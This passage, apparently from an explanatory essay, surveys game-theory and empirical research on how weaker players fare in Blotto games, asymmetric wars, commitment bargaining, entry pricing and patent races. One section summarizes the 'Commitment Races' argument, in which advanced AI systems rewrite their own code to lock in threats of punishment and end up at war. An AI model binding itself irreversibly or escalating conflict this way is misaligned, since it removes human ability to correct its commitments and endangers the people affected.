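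*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) finds a similar result for players who pay for each unit of effort instead of having a fixed budget. A player's prize depends on how many fields that player wins, and the prize may go entirely to whoever wins the majority. If μ is at most 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of fields, the only equilibrium is for each side to spread its effort evenly across the fields, however unequal the two sides are. With nine fields, μ must be 0.2 or less, so this guarantee applies only when luck plays a very large part.

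### What people do in experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both versions with 128 students at Purdue University. In each pair, one student had 200 tokens and the other had 120, and both had to divide all their tokens among eight boxes. Each student played 15 rounds in which whoever put more tokens in a box won it, and 15 in which each box was a lottery.

When the larger number of tokens won a box, the weaker students should have left each box empty 40% of the time and otherwise put in a random amount up to 50 tokens. They did often leave boxes empty, and they won 29% of the boxes, close to the predicted 30%. In the lottery version they won 36%, close to the predicted 37.5%. These results are closer to the theory than those of most contest experiments, probably because players with a fixed budget can't overspend.

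The students did less well on the details. In the lottery version, students in the weaker position should have put exactly 15 tokens in each box, but they did so only about a third of the time. Students who strayed further from an even spread won less. In the version where the larger number won, both sides chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than they should have.

The students were also too predictable, though they repeated their allocations most often when doing so did little harm. In half of the sessions, they faced a randomly chosen opponent each round, and in the other half they kept the same one. When the larger number of tokens won a box, the stronger students left a box's allocation unchanged from one round to the next 52% of the time against changing opponents and about 18% against a regular one. For the weaker students, the figures were 36% and 24%. Repeating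 an allocation did no measurable harm against changing opponents, who had little chance to learn the pattern. Against a regular opponent, students who varied their allocations more won more boxes, although very large changes were harmful.

Weaker players may be able to exploit some of these habits. Students facing changing opponents tended to put more tokens into a box they had just won. The stronger students also put an average of 26 tokens in the first box on the screen but only 22 in the last. A weaker player who noticed this should have competed more often for the last box, but the weaker students neglected it too.

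*Do the Weak Stand a Chance?* (Avrahami and Kareev, 2009) studies a competition in which only a small sample of each player's performance counts. A stronger player would always win if everything counted, but a weaker one has a chance if, say, an inspector looks at only a few days' work. The weaker player should concede enough days to be able to match the stronger player on the rest. In an experiment with 144 people, both weak and strong players took account of their relative strength in this way.

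*Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions* (Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment in which some fields were more likely to count than others. Weaker players gave up more fields. With experience, players moved towards the allocations that won more often. So people seem to grasp the general idea without knowing the theory, but they may need help to be unpredictable.

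### Do weaker sides win wars this way?

Guerrilla warfare resembles the weaker player's strategy in Blotto. Guerrillas leave most places to the invader and launch surprise attacks where the invader is weak. Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese communists in a long guerrilla war, advised them to "avoid the solid, attack the hollow".

Arreguín-Toft divides strategies in unequal wars into direct ones, which aim to destroy the other side's ability to fight, and indirect ones, which aim to destroy its will to fight. A weaker defender can meet the invading army directly or fight as guerrillas. A stronger attacker can attack the defender's army or resort to what he calls barbarism, which mostly means attacking civilians. He expects the stronger side to win when both sides use the same approach, because nothing offsets its advantage in power. When the approaches differ, he expects the war to drag on and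 the weaker side to win.

The French Ministry of Defence's reading note reproduces his figures for 1800 to 2003.

| | Number of wars | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides used the same approach | 151 | 23.2% |
| The sides used opposite approaches | 22 | 63.6% |

In the data in Arreguín-Toft's article, which end in 1998, wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

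Arreguín-Toft's main example is the Vietnam War, where he estimates that the American side had about 53 times North Vietnam's power. From 1965, North Vietnamese and Vietcong units fought pitched battles against American forces and usually lost. The North then moved more of its resources into the guerrilla war in the South. He thinks American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the fighting went on for another four years and American public opinion turned against the war.

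Arreguín-Toft disputes Mack's view that the United States lost because it had less at stake. He argues that American leaders cared a great deal about South Vietnam and limited the war mainly because they feared Chinese intervention. He attributes North Vietnam's resolve to nationalism and anger at American bombing, not to its being the weaker side.

The two explanations can both be true, since guerrilla warfare can make a war long and unequal resolve can then determine who gives up first. Arreguín-Toft agrees that political pressure at home drove the United States out, and argues that it matters only when victory takes longer than expected. His statistics don't measure resolve, so they can't show how well guerrilla warfare would work against an equally determined opponent.

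There are also several reasons to doubt that the true difference is as large as 23% against 64%.

- Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. Wars with opposite approaches last longer, so they are probably more likely to be unfinished.
- He counts a bombing campaign that kills civilians as barbarism if it continued after damage assessments had cast doubt on whether it was working. This means that some campaigns count as indirect attacks partly because they were failing.
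- In 39 of the wars, the sides used more than one combination of strategies, and he had to reduce each war to one. He counts the South African War of 1899–1902 as a British victory with the same approach on both sides, because it ended with the Boers fighting as guerrillas and the British using concentration camps. He argues that this procedure works against his theory by hiding the stronger side's early failures. When he counts each phase separately, the weaker side wins 78% of those with opposite approaches and 23% of the others. But phases of the same war are not independent pieces of evidence.
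- Weaker sides choose their strategies. Guerrillas need a refuge, such as mountains or a friendly border, and the support of the local population. A side with both would probably do better than average whatever strategy it used. Arreguín-Toft did check whether outside support explained the result. Among weaker sides that received none, those in wars with opposite approaches were still three times as likely to win. That leaves terrain and local support as possible explanations.
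- The second group is small. The weaker side won 14 of the 22 wars with opposite approaches, and chance alone could easily move the rate anywhere between about 43% and 80%. If four of those victories had been miscoded, the rate would fall to 45%.

The difference is statistically significant despite the small numbers, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. Still, 35 of the weaker side's 49 victories came in wars where both sides used the same approach, so fighting directly is not always hopeless.

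The theory also explains little of why weaker sides have won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft reports that opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of cases in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998. If the success rates in the table had stayed the same, this change would have raised the weaker side's share of wins by about 7 percentage points. The actual rise was about 39 points, so something else must have changed as well.

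The evidence gives a weaker side some reason to avoid the stronger side's main force, but it doesn't test the Blotto formula. Unlike Blotto players, guerrillas can win without holding any territory if the invader gets tired and leaves. A Blotto player that abandons a field also loses only the value of that field, while guerrillas leave their farms and families in the opponent's hands and depend on its restraint. The Boers decided to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently, and as many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps. An opponent can also destroy the guerrillas' refuge. Russia defeated the Murids of the Caucasus in 1859 after cutting down much of the forest in Chechnya, which let it bring heavy artillery within range of their mountain strongholds. A small company faces a milder version of this problem if it abandons a market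 and its rival can use the profits from there to attack the company's remaining markets.

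## Choosing when to move and what to commit to

In most of the contests described so far, both sides choose at the same time. A weaker player can sometimes do better by choosing first and making sure it can't change its mind. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains why using a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this, so if the buyer merely insists on paying no more than $16,000, the seller can hold out for more. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet therefore does best to accept $16,000.

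The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse. Being richer or cleverer than the seller would not have helped him in the same way, because a negotiator who is free to concede can be pushed into conceding.

### What a commitment needs

A commitment works only if the other side sees it in time, understands it, and believes its maker can't easily undo it. The house buyer's bet may fail the last test. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that the seller can't afford to negotiate with them all.

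People usually bind themselves in less artificial ways. A company can send a negotiator whose instructions nobody can change before the deadline. Union leaders can convince their members that the employer can pay $2, so that the leaders would risk their own positions by accepting $1.60. A side can also stake its reputation, but only if other people will see the outcome. A union that deals with many employers can plausibly say that a concession to one would badly weaken its position with the rest, but an employer with a single plant and a single union can't make that argument. The side with more business elsewhere may well be the stronger player, so a weaker player should check whether its opponent has a better way to commit.

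A commitment can also be too strong. If the seller would rather keep the house than accept less than $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that would have suited both sides. A forfeit of only $2,000 would let the buyer pay up to $18,000, so the sale could go ahead, but the seller could then hold out for $18,000.

### Moving first in a lottery contest

In the 4-to-1 lottery contest, the prize is worth 4 to the stronger player and 1 to the weaker. When they choose at the same time, they spend 0.64 and 0.16. Suppose instead that the weaker player spends W first, and the stronger player sees this before choosing its own effort, S. The stronger player's best response still satisfies 4W/(S + W)² = 1, so it brings total effort up to

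S + W = 2√W

The weaker player's chance of winning is W divided by this total, which is √W/2. Its expected payoff is therefore

√W/2 − W

A small increase in effort raises the first term at the rate 1/(4√W) and subtracts 1 per unit of effort. The two rates are equal when W = 1/16, or 0.0625. Total effort is then 0.5, so the stronger player's effort is 0.4375.

If the stronger player moves first and chooses effort S, the weaker player responds by bringing total effort up to √S when S is below 1, and stays out otherwise. For S below 1, the stronger player's payoff is 4√S − S, which rises with S. Once S reaches 1, the weaker player stays out, so any further effort would be wasted.

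| Who moves first | Stronger player's effort | Weaker player's effort | Weaker player's chance of winning | Stronger player's payoff | Weaker player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| Weaker player | 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 12.5% | 3.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Stronger player | 1 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 0 |

The weaker player gains by moving first even though it wins less often, because the effort it saves is worth more than the expected winnings it gives up. This advantage grows with the gap in strength. In a 9-to-1 contest, moving first raises the weaker player's payoff from 0.010 to 0.028, but between equals it makes no difference.

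Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that this pattern is general. A favourite that moves first spends more than it would if both sides chose at the same time, while an underdog that moves first spends less. Each wants the other to spend less. If the underdog makes extra effort, the favourite spends more to protect its lead, so the underdog should hold back. The favourite should spend heavily, because the underdog responds to extra effort by giving up.

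This advice is for a contest with one opponent. Dixit also found that in a contest with many players, a player should commit to more effort than usual if no rival has a better than even chance of winning, whatever its own strength. A small company facing five medium-sized ones should not assume that committing to less effort will help it.

*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Baik and Shogren, 2008), a reprint of a 1992 comment on Dixit's paper, points out that a contest is more wasteful when the favourite moves first and less wasteful when the underdog does. In the table, total effort is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. To study who would move first if the players could choose, Baik and Shogren, and independently Wolfgang Leininger, added an earlier stage in which each side decides whether to move early or late. If both choose the same time, they play the ordinary simultaneous contest.

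The weaker player should always move early. It then gets 0.04 instead of 0 if the stronger player also moves early, and 0.0625 instead of 0.04 if the stronger player waits. The stronger player can work this out, and it prefers to wait because waiting gives it 3.0625, while moving at the same time gives it 2.56. Both players therefore prefer this order to any other.

Moving first can also make it worthwhile to enter. The small engineering firm in the earlier example should not have bought a $50,000 safety certificate to compete for a contract, because it could expect to gain only $40,000 from bidding. If it can commit first to spending $62,500, and its rival responds by spending $437,500, its expected gain from bidding rises to $62,500 and the certificate is worth buying.

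However, a low effort is harder to commit to than a high one, because a player that has spent little can still spend more. Once the rival has settled on $437,500, the small firm would like to raise its spending to about $224,000, which would give it a 34% chance of winning and an expected gain of about $115,000. A rival that foresees this won't reduce its own spending. The small firm therefore has to rule out a later increase, for instance by submitting a final bid early or assigning its engineers to other work.

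There is little evidence that people behave this way. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports a laboratory contest in which favourites who moved first spent more than in the simultaneous equilibrium. Underdogs often chose the best response, and the players wasted more of the prize overall. These findings support the half of the theory that is bad for the weaker player, but they don't show that a stronger player cuts back when a weaker one moves first and spends little. March and Sahm's experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since the stronger students hardly cut back at all when the prize was large. If the large firm ignored the small firm's restraint and spent $640,000, a $62,500 bid would gain only about $26,500 on average, less than the cost of the certificate.

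The theory also changes when fighting reduces the value of the prize. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, show that the two sides may choose to move together, or the favourite may lead. In the extreme case, the only drawback of effort is the damage it does to the prize. Both sides then respond to extra effort from the other in the same way, either by increasing their own or by reducing it, so there is no longer a clear reason for the weaker side to go first. But whenever the sides move in turn in this model, the leader still makes less effort than it would if both moved at once.

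In an all-pay auction, moving first does nothing for the weaker player, because the stronger one can see its effort and outspend it.

### Staying small to avoid a price war

In business, a firm can move first and gently by entering a market in a way that makes it impossible for the firm to take a large share. Gelman and Salop (1982) call this judo economics in *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*, because the entrant uses the incumbent's size against it.

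Suppose 100 customers will each pay up to $10 for a product that costs nothing to make. The incumbent charges $10 and earns $1,000. A newcomer offers the same product for $8, but customers prefer the incumbent's brand when the prices are equal. If the newcomer could serve everyone, the incumbent would match its price and earn $800, leaving the newcomer with no customers.

If the newcomer can make only 10 units, the incumbent does better to leave it alone. The incumbent earns $900 by keeping its price at $10 and selling to the other 90 customers, compared with $800 if it matches the newcomer's price. The newcomer sells all 10 units and earns $80. This plan needs both the small capacity, which limits what the incumbent loses by tolerating the newcomer, and the low price, which makes retaliation expensive.

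The newcomer doesn't have to stay quite so small. With a capacity of k units, it can charge up to 10 − k/10 dollars before the incumbent prefers to match. In theory, its best plan is to sell 50 units at $5, for $250. But the incumbent would then earn $500 whether it matched or not, so the newcomer would be relying on the incumbent's goodwill. If the newcomer added one more unit at that price, the incumbent would gain by matching, and the newcomer's sales would fall to zero. Selling 40 units at $5.50 would be safer. The newcomer would earn $220, and the incumbent would earn $600 by tolerating it but only $550 by matching.

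An entrant should check two things before relying on this.

- Can the incumbent cut prices only for the customers the entrant approaches? If so, it can retaliate without losing money on everyone else. Some incumbents have promised every customer the benefit of any discount they give, which makes selective cuts impossible. Others have contracts that require them to match a competitor's offer to a particular customer, and those are dangerous for an entrant.
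- Will the incumbent believe that the entrant will stay small? A company can add machines in secret or buy extra output from subcontractors. Gelman and Salop suggest designing a product that only some customers want. Changing the design later might require new equipment and a new advertising campaign, so the incumbent has less reason to worry.

An entrant can earn more by selling transferable coupons that let the holder buy at its low price. If the incumbent has lower costs, it may prefer to accept the coupons itself, and the entrant then profits without producing anything.

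A newcomer with a real advantage may not need to limit its capacity. Cracau's *Judo Economics in Markets with Asymmetric Firms* finds that doing so can become unnecessary when the firms differ in costs or quality. For example, if the incumbent's unit cost were $6 and the newcomer's $4, the newcomer could charge just under $6, and the incumbent would lose money by matching that price.

### When looking harmless pays

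Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, offer a more general way to decide whether to look weak or strong. They consider a firm that invests before it competes. The right choice depends on whether the investment would make the firm more aggressive and whether its rival would respond to aggression by fighting harder or backing down.

If the rival would respond to aggression by fighting harder, the firm should invest less and look harmless, which is called the puppy-dog ploy. Firms that compete on price are often in this position, because a price cut by one tends to provoke a cut by the other. The weaker player in a lottery contest is in the same position. If the rival would back down, the firm should invest heavily and look as threatening as it can. Some investments, however, make a firm less aggressive. A firm with many loyal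 customers has little to gain from cutting its price, so building up that loyalty can reassure a rival, which is called the fat-cat effect.

Looking harmless can be a mistake against a rival that would back down if challenged. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm moves first and produces only 2, its rival expands to 5 and the first firm earns just 10. If it produces 6 instead, the rival cuts back to 3 and the first firm earns 18.

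Before choosing when to move, a weaker player should ask how its opponent would respond if the weaker player tried harder. The answer can change during a contest. In a lottery contest, a player responds to a rival's extra effort by spending more if it is ahead and less if it is behind, so a weaker player that has overtaken its opponent no longer has a reason to look harmless.

### Commitments that nobody checks

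So far, the second player has seen the first one's choice at no cost. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) shows that, in theory, the value of committing disappears if the second player has to pay anything at all to see the first one's effort.

In the 4-to-1 contest, for example, suppose the stronger player expects the weaker one to commit to 0.0625. It has no reason to pay to confirm this, so it spends 0.4375 without looking. But if the stronger player isn't going to look, the weaker player does better by spending 0.224. The stronger player can predict that too, so it won't spend 0.4375. Neither side would want to change its effort only when the weaker player spends 0.16 and the stronger one 0.64, as they would if they moved simultaneously.

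Morgan and Várdy prove that the weaker player wouldn't want to choose its effort at random, even to make itself worth watching. However likely it thinks the other side is to look, a single level of effort gives it the highest payoff, so it would choose that level every time.

Commitment keeps its value if the second player can see the first player's results instead of effort, and if looking is easy enough. A long jumper can see how far a rival has jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Luck affects the distance, so the jumper can't predict it and has a reason to look. Lobbying is more like a contest in which rivals can see effort but not results. It may be easy to find out what a pressure group has paid a lobbying firm, but nobody knows how well the money has worked until the vote.

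Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, objects that real players can usually buy better or worse information, not just perfect information or none. Commitment can then keep its full value, because the first mover may gain by being unpredictable and the second mover has a reason to find out more. But Pelosse shows this for a favourite that moves first, so the result doesn't help the weaker player much.

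A better reason not to take Morgan and Várdy's result too literally is that it assumes the stronger player can calculate exactly what the weaker one will do. Most real opponents can't, because they don't know each other's costs or how much the other wants the prize. Morgan and Várdy cite work by Giovanni Maggi showing that such private information can restore the value of commitment. In the contract example, a large firm that wrongly expected its small rival to spend the usual $160,000 would gain about $58,000 by learning that the true figure was $62,500, so it would probably check. Still, a weaker player that wants its restraint to have an effect shouldn't assume that the other side is checking, and should make its restraint visible without any effort or expense on the other side's part.

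### Announcing where resources will go

A player that divides its resources among several fields could also commit by announcing part of its plan. In the Colonel Blotto game, an announcement might persuade the stronger player to give up a field, even though the weaker player depends on being unpredictable.

*When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) studies public commitment in General Lotto, a simpler version of Blotto. One player publicly places some resources on a field. The opponent must either match them and win that field, or leave it. Both then compete for the remaining fields with whatever they have left. Chandan and colleagues prove that the weaker player never gains from committing this way against a single opponent.

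Suppose a small firm with 50 hours of staff time competes against a large one with 100 for contracts worth $1 million in total. Without any announcement, the small firm wins $250,000 on average. If it announces that it will spend 25 hours on a contract worth a quarter of the total, the large firm will match it. The small firm then has 25 hours left against 75 and wins only $125,000 on average from the rest.

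The small firm can scare the large firm away from a less valuable contract, but it loses more than it gains. If one contract is worth $20,000, announcing 10 hours for it is enough to make the large firm leave it alone. The small firm wins the $20,000, but with its remaining 40 hours against the large firm's 100, it can expect only $196,000 from the other contracts. Its expected total is $216,000, which is $34,000 less than if it had announced nothing.

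An announcement can help a weaker player when the stronger one is also fighting someone else. Suppose a large company with 100 staff faces two smaller ones in separate regions. The first has 90 staff in a region worth $1.5 million, and the second has 80 in a region worth $1 million. Without an announcement, the large company sends everyone to the first region, so the first small company wins $675,000 on average and the second keeps its whole region.

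Now the first small company announces that it is putting 9 people on a customer worth $500,000. The large company matches them and takes the customer. The rest of the first region is worth only $1 million, and 81 people are defending it, so the second region becomes a slightly easier target. The large company sends most of its remaining staff there and leaves only about 10 in the first region. The first small company now wins about $935,000, while the second one's winnings fall from $1 million to about $497,000.

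In effect, the first small company has sacrificed a customer to redirect the attack. The plan is very delicate because the large company concentrates on whichever region is slightly easier to win. If the first small company announced 11 people instead of 9, it would have 79 left, the attack would stay in its own region, and it would win only about $497,000. The plan also harms a company that might have been a useful ally.

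The weaker player has another opening when the two sides want different things. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* that a weaker player can't gain by announcing resources, even on several fields, when both sides value the fields alike. But if there are two fields and each side cares most about a different one, the weaker player can put its resources on the field it wants, and the stronger player may be happy to let it have that field.

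Announcing its plans mostly protects the weaker player against a bad result. These games can have several equilibria, some much worse for the weaker player than others. In one example, an announcement improved on the second-best equilibrium by up to 20%, but usually improved on the best one by only about 1%. A weaker player should therefore keep its plans secret unless it has a specific reason to think the other side will go elsewhere.

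### When both sides rush to commit

In the 4-to-1 lottery contest, the stronger player is willing to wait, so neither player needs to hurry. In other situations, whoever commits first has an advantage. In the market where the price is 12 minus total output, the first firm to commit to producing 6 earns 18 and the other earns 9. If each firm commits to 6 before learning what the other has done, total output is 12, the price is zero and both earn nothing.

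Schelling described the same danger in a world where people bargain by letter and every signed offer is binding. If a buyer's letter offering $16,000 crosses with a seller's letter demanding $19,000, they can't make a deal, even if both would have accepted $17,500. He also noticed that being out of reach can help. A person who can't receive messages can't be deterred by someone else's commitment, and if the other side knows this, the other side has to hold back.

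*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) extends this to players who could race to commit before thinking properly. The post is about players who care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how they came to face those choices. Such players give in to a credible commitment because resisting would only make things worse for them, so others gain by committing against them. Each player therefore wants to commit before learning what the others have done, since it might learn of a commitment that it would have to give in to. The outcome depends less on who acts first by the clock than on who learns about whose commitment.

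A player who thinks for longer would make better commitments, but risks discovering that someone else has already made one. The players might all be better off if everyone waited, but each has a reason to hurry. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They define a fair division slightly differently, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

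One objection is that people rarely end up in fights like this. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves very firmly, whereas an AI system might be able to by changing its own code. Such a system might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long written about AI risk and decision theory, replied that only players who respond foolishly to commitments would get caught in such a race. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one of them commits to demanding $6. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would agree with a probability of slightly less than 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so making it gains nothing. By the same method, a demand for $9 should be accepted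 with a probability of slightly less than 5/9.

This policy is useful for a weaker player because it removes the reward for bullying without making every disagreement end in disaster. But against someone who has already committed to demanding $6, agreeing five times in six earns about $3.33 on average, while always agreeing would earn $4. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if it discourages such demands, so the other side has to know about it before committing.

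It also does less to prevent conflict when people sincerely disagree about what is fair. If the other person believes their fair share is $6 and won't take less, about one deal in six will fail even though neither side is trying to exploit the other. A player that committed long ago, expecting everyone to give in, may not be able to back down when it meets someone who won't. Yudkowsky's reply shows that giving in is not the only sensible response to a commitment, but it doesn't provide a general method for avoiding these races.

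A weaker player can reduce the danger by finding out whether its opponent also gains from moving first. If the opponent would rather wait, as in the lottery contest, the weaker player can take its time and concentrate on being believed. If both want to go first, it should check for an existing commitment before committing, and leave itself a way out in case the two commitments conflict. The house buyer could do this by adding a clause that cancels the bet if the seller had already made a binding commitment. The clause would have to require proof of when the seller committed, or he could defeat the bet by inventing an earlier commitment.

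## Chasing the leader in a research race

A laggard in a research race rarely has to decide its total effort at the start. It can spend for a while, see how both sides are doing, and then decide whether to continue. That decision is hardest when the first to finish takes the whole prize, as with a patent.

### When to stay in

Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth 10. A breakthrough takes either company a year on average and costs it 2. While both are working, the next breakthrough comes after half a year on average, so each company spends about 1 before it comes. Both companies are equally likely to make it.

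Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough and the laggard needs two, so the laggard must make the next two to win. Each side is equally likely to make each breakthrough, which gives the laggard a one-in-four chance at a prize of 10, worth 2.5 on average. The laggard spends 1 on the first breakthrough and, half the time, another 1 on the second, for an expected cost of 1.5. Its expected net gain is 1.0, so it should stay in the race.

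A laggard that needs three breakthroughs has a one in eight chance of winning the patent, so its expected winnings are 1.25. Its expected cost is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so it expects to lose 0.5 and should leave the race. The patent would have to be worth more than 14 for the laggard to stay, or more than 30 if it needed four breakthroughs.

Other things matter besides the size of the gap. In each row of this table, the laggard is one breakthrough behind and quits if it falls two behind.

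| Breakthroughs the leader needs | Breakthroughs the laggard needs | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | +1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | +0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | −0.375 |

The chance of winning is the same each time, but a longer race costs more. In the second row, the laggard gains only because it can quit. If it had to stay to the end, it would break even. A laggard in a long race should therefore avoid contracts and public promises that would make it hard to stop, even though binding oneself can be useful in bargaining.

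These figures assume that the companies have equal speeds and costs, that each sees the other's breakthroughs, and that the loser gets nothing. They also assume that the leader never quits or speeds up, and that a company's chance of a breakthrough doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. Even if the companies' speeds differ, a laggard needing two breakthroughs should leave only if the leader is more than three times as fast. If the leader were twice as fast, the laggard would win only one time in nine, but it would still expect to gain about 0.2 because the race would end before it spent much.

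### How a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, describes a race in which a company's chance of making the discovery depends on the total time it has spent on research. One company could profit by working alone, but two starting with no prior research would both lose money if neither ever quit. If one of them starts slightly earlier, the other should not start at all.

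A company that starts a research race later than its rival should save its money and stay out, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's. Once a company has enough experience, it is worthwhile for it to stay in the race whatever its rival does. The company that started first will reach that point first, and the other will then have to quit. Both can foresee this. The laggard could make the discovery first by luck, but it can never become the more likely winner, because the leader gains experience just as quickly.

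The laggard has a reason to compete if it can leap ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen. One is when the research has stages, as in the example with breakthroughs. A laggard that completes the first stage early can suddenly have the better chance of winning, and the former leader may then quit instead.

The other way is to make progress before the leader notices. Suppose a patent is again worth 10, the leader needs one more step, and the laggard needs two. Progress no longer depends on luck. In each period, a company can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3, and it learns what its rival did only when the period ends. If both reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

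If the leader always took one step, the laggard could take two, tie, and gain 2 on average. If the leader always took two, the laggard would quit and the leader would waste money. So both have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader takes one step 60% of the time and the laggard quits 60% of the time. The laggard breaks even on average, so it should not pay anything extra to be in this position.

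In this version of the race, a laggard two or more steps behind should always quit, however valuable the patent is. A laggard also can't surprise a leader that watches it constantly. As the delay before each side sees the other's work shrinks towards zero, the laggard has to be closer and closer to the leader for competing to make sense. Fudenberg and colleagues think a laggard's expected gain could be above zero in reality if discoveries depended enough on luck and rivals went long enough without seeing each other's work.

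### Who tries harder

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modeled a race in which companies can vary their effort and luck matters. They found that the leader tries harder than the laggard, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race.

The patent example with breakthroughs helps explain this. If each company needs one more breakthrough, the next one decides whether a company gets 10 or nothing. If the leader needs one and the laggard needs two, the leader gets 10 if it makes the next breakthrough and a level race, worth 4 to it, if the laggard does. The next breakthrough is therefore worth 6 to the leader. It is worth 4 to the laggard, which otherwise gets nothing. If the laggard needs three and stays in anyway, the next breakthrough is worth 4 to the leader and only 1 to the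 laggard.

A laggard that is about to draw level should expect the race to become more expensive. If it can afford to catch up but not to compete at the higher level of spending that follows, it may do better to stop early. When luck plays little part in the race, the leader may not even respond to a distant laggard. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that, in its model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

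### What happens in real and laboratory races

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' stepwise race with 94 people. The first to collect 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy no points, one for 0.2 or two for 0.8, and both players got a free point if both had bought something. In eight of the ten races, one player started two or four points ahead, so in theory the other should have given up at once.

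Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Level players bought the most points and those behind bought the fewest, as the theory predicts. But those behind kept buying, averaging 0.84 points per round in the longer races and 0.96 in the shorter ones, compared with about 1.5 for leaders. Some of this was reasonable, because the averages include rounds in which a player was only one point behind. Much of it was probably false hope, which faded with experience. In sessions that began with the short races, for example, players who were behind cut their purchases from 0.97 points per round in the first half to 0.59 in the second.

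The results are less clear-cut when progress depends on luck. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) experimentally tested the model from Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper of the same name. Leaders didn't invest more than laggards who were fairly close behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the end, but people generally invested more as they advanced, so the increase may have had little to do with their rivals.

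Contrary to what Harris and Vickers predict, Lerner (1997) found in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* that computer disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, such as among companies that made drives for their own use. These findings fit work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a company already profiting from the current technology has less to gain by replacing it.

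Competing in disk drives also differs from racing for a single patent because a company that loses one round can still sell drives and try again in the next. But fierce competition doesn't always encourage laggards. Kassab and Xie cite an experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which competition led companies that were level with each other to invest more and laggards to invest less.

A laggard should therefore look at what the leader would lose by standing still, rather than assume that the leader will outspend it or that catching up will scare the leader off. If the leader's current product is very profitable and hard to replace, the laggard may have more time than the models suggest.

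### Ways to catch up

A laggard that can't win by doing the same research as the leader may still win another way. The table uses the earlier example, in which the laggard needs three breakthroughs and the leader needs one. The second and third rows depend on illustrative figures.

| Method | What the laggard does | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the leader | Makes three ordinary breakthroughs | 12.5% | −0.5 |
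| Take a long shot | Tries one approach that would finish the race, but takes four years on average | 20% | +0.4 |
| Imitate | Copies the leader's last two breakthroughs in half the usual time and at half the cost, then makes the final one itself | 22% | +0.7 |
| Buy | Pays the leader for its technology and stops racing | 0% | Earnings from using the technology, minus the price |

The long shot is slower on average than three ordinary breakthroughs, which would take three years. It is still the better choice because the laggard has to finish before the leader, who will probably be done in about a year, and one lucky event is more likely to happen that soon than three breakthroughs in a row. The long shot would stop being worthwhile if it took more than five years on average.

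Trying a new approach works only if it is independent of the leader's. If the leader can see that it is promising and quickly adopt it, the laggard will have funded the leader's research. A laggard can also gamble on finishing sooner by cutting safety checks, but others may be harmed if something goes wrong.

Imitation is useful because repeating a discovery is often easier than making it. But even if copying were instant and took no effort, it would only bring the follower level with the leader, since nobody has made the final breakthrough yet. The leader can also hide its methods. Imitation is therefore most useful where second place is still profitable.

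Cheap imitation can also affect whether companies race at all. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, studied two equal companies that could enter a growing market, where the cost of going first differs from the cost of following. Depending on the conditions, the companies either race to be first or each wait for the other. Waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain. A small company planning to follow should check whether its rival is also planning to follow.

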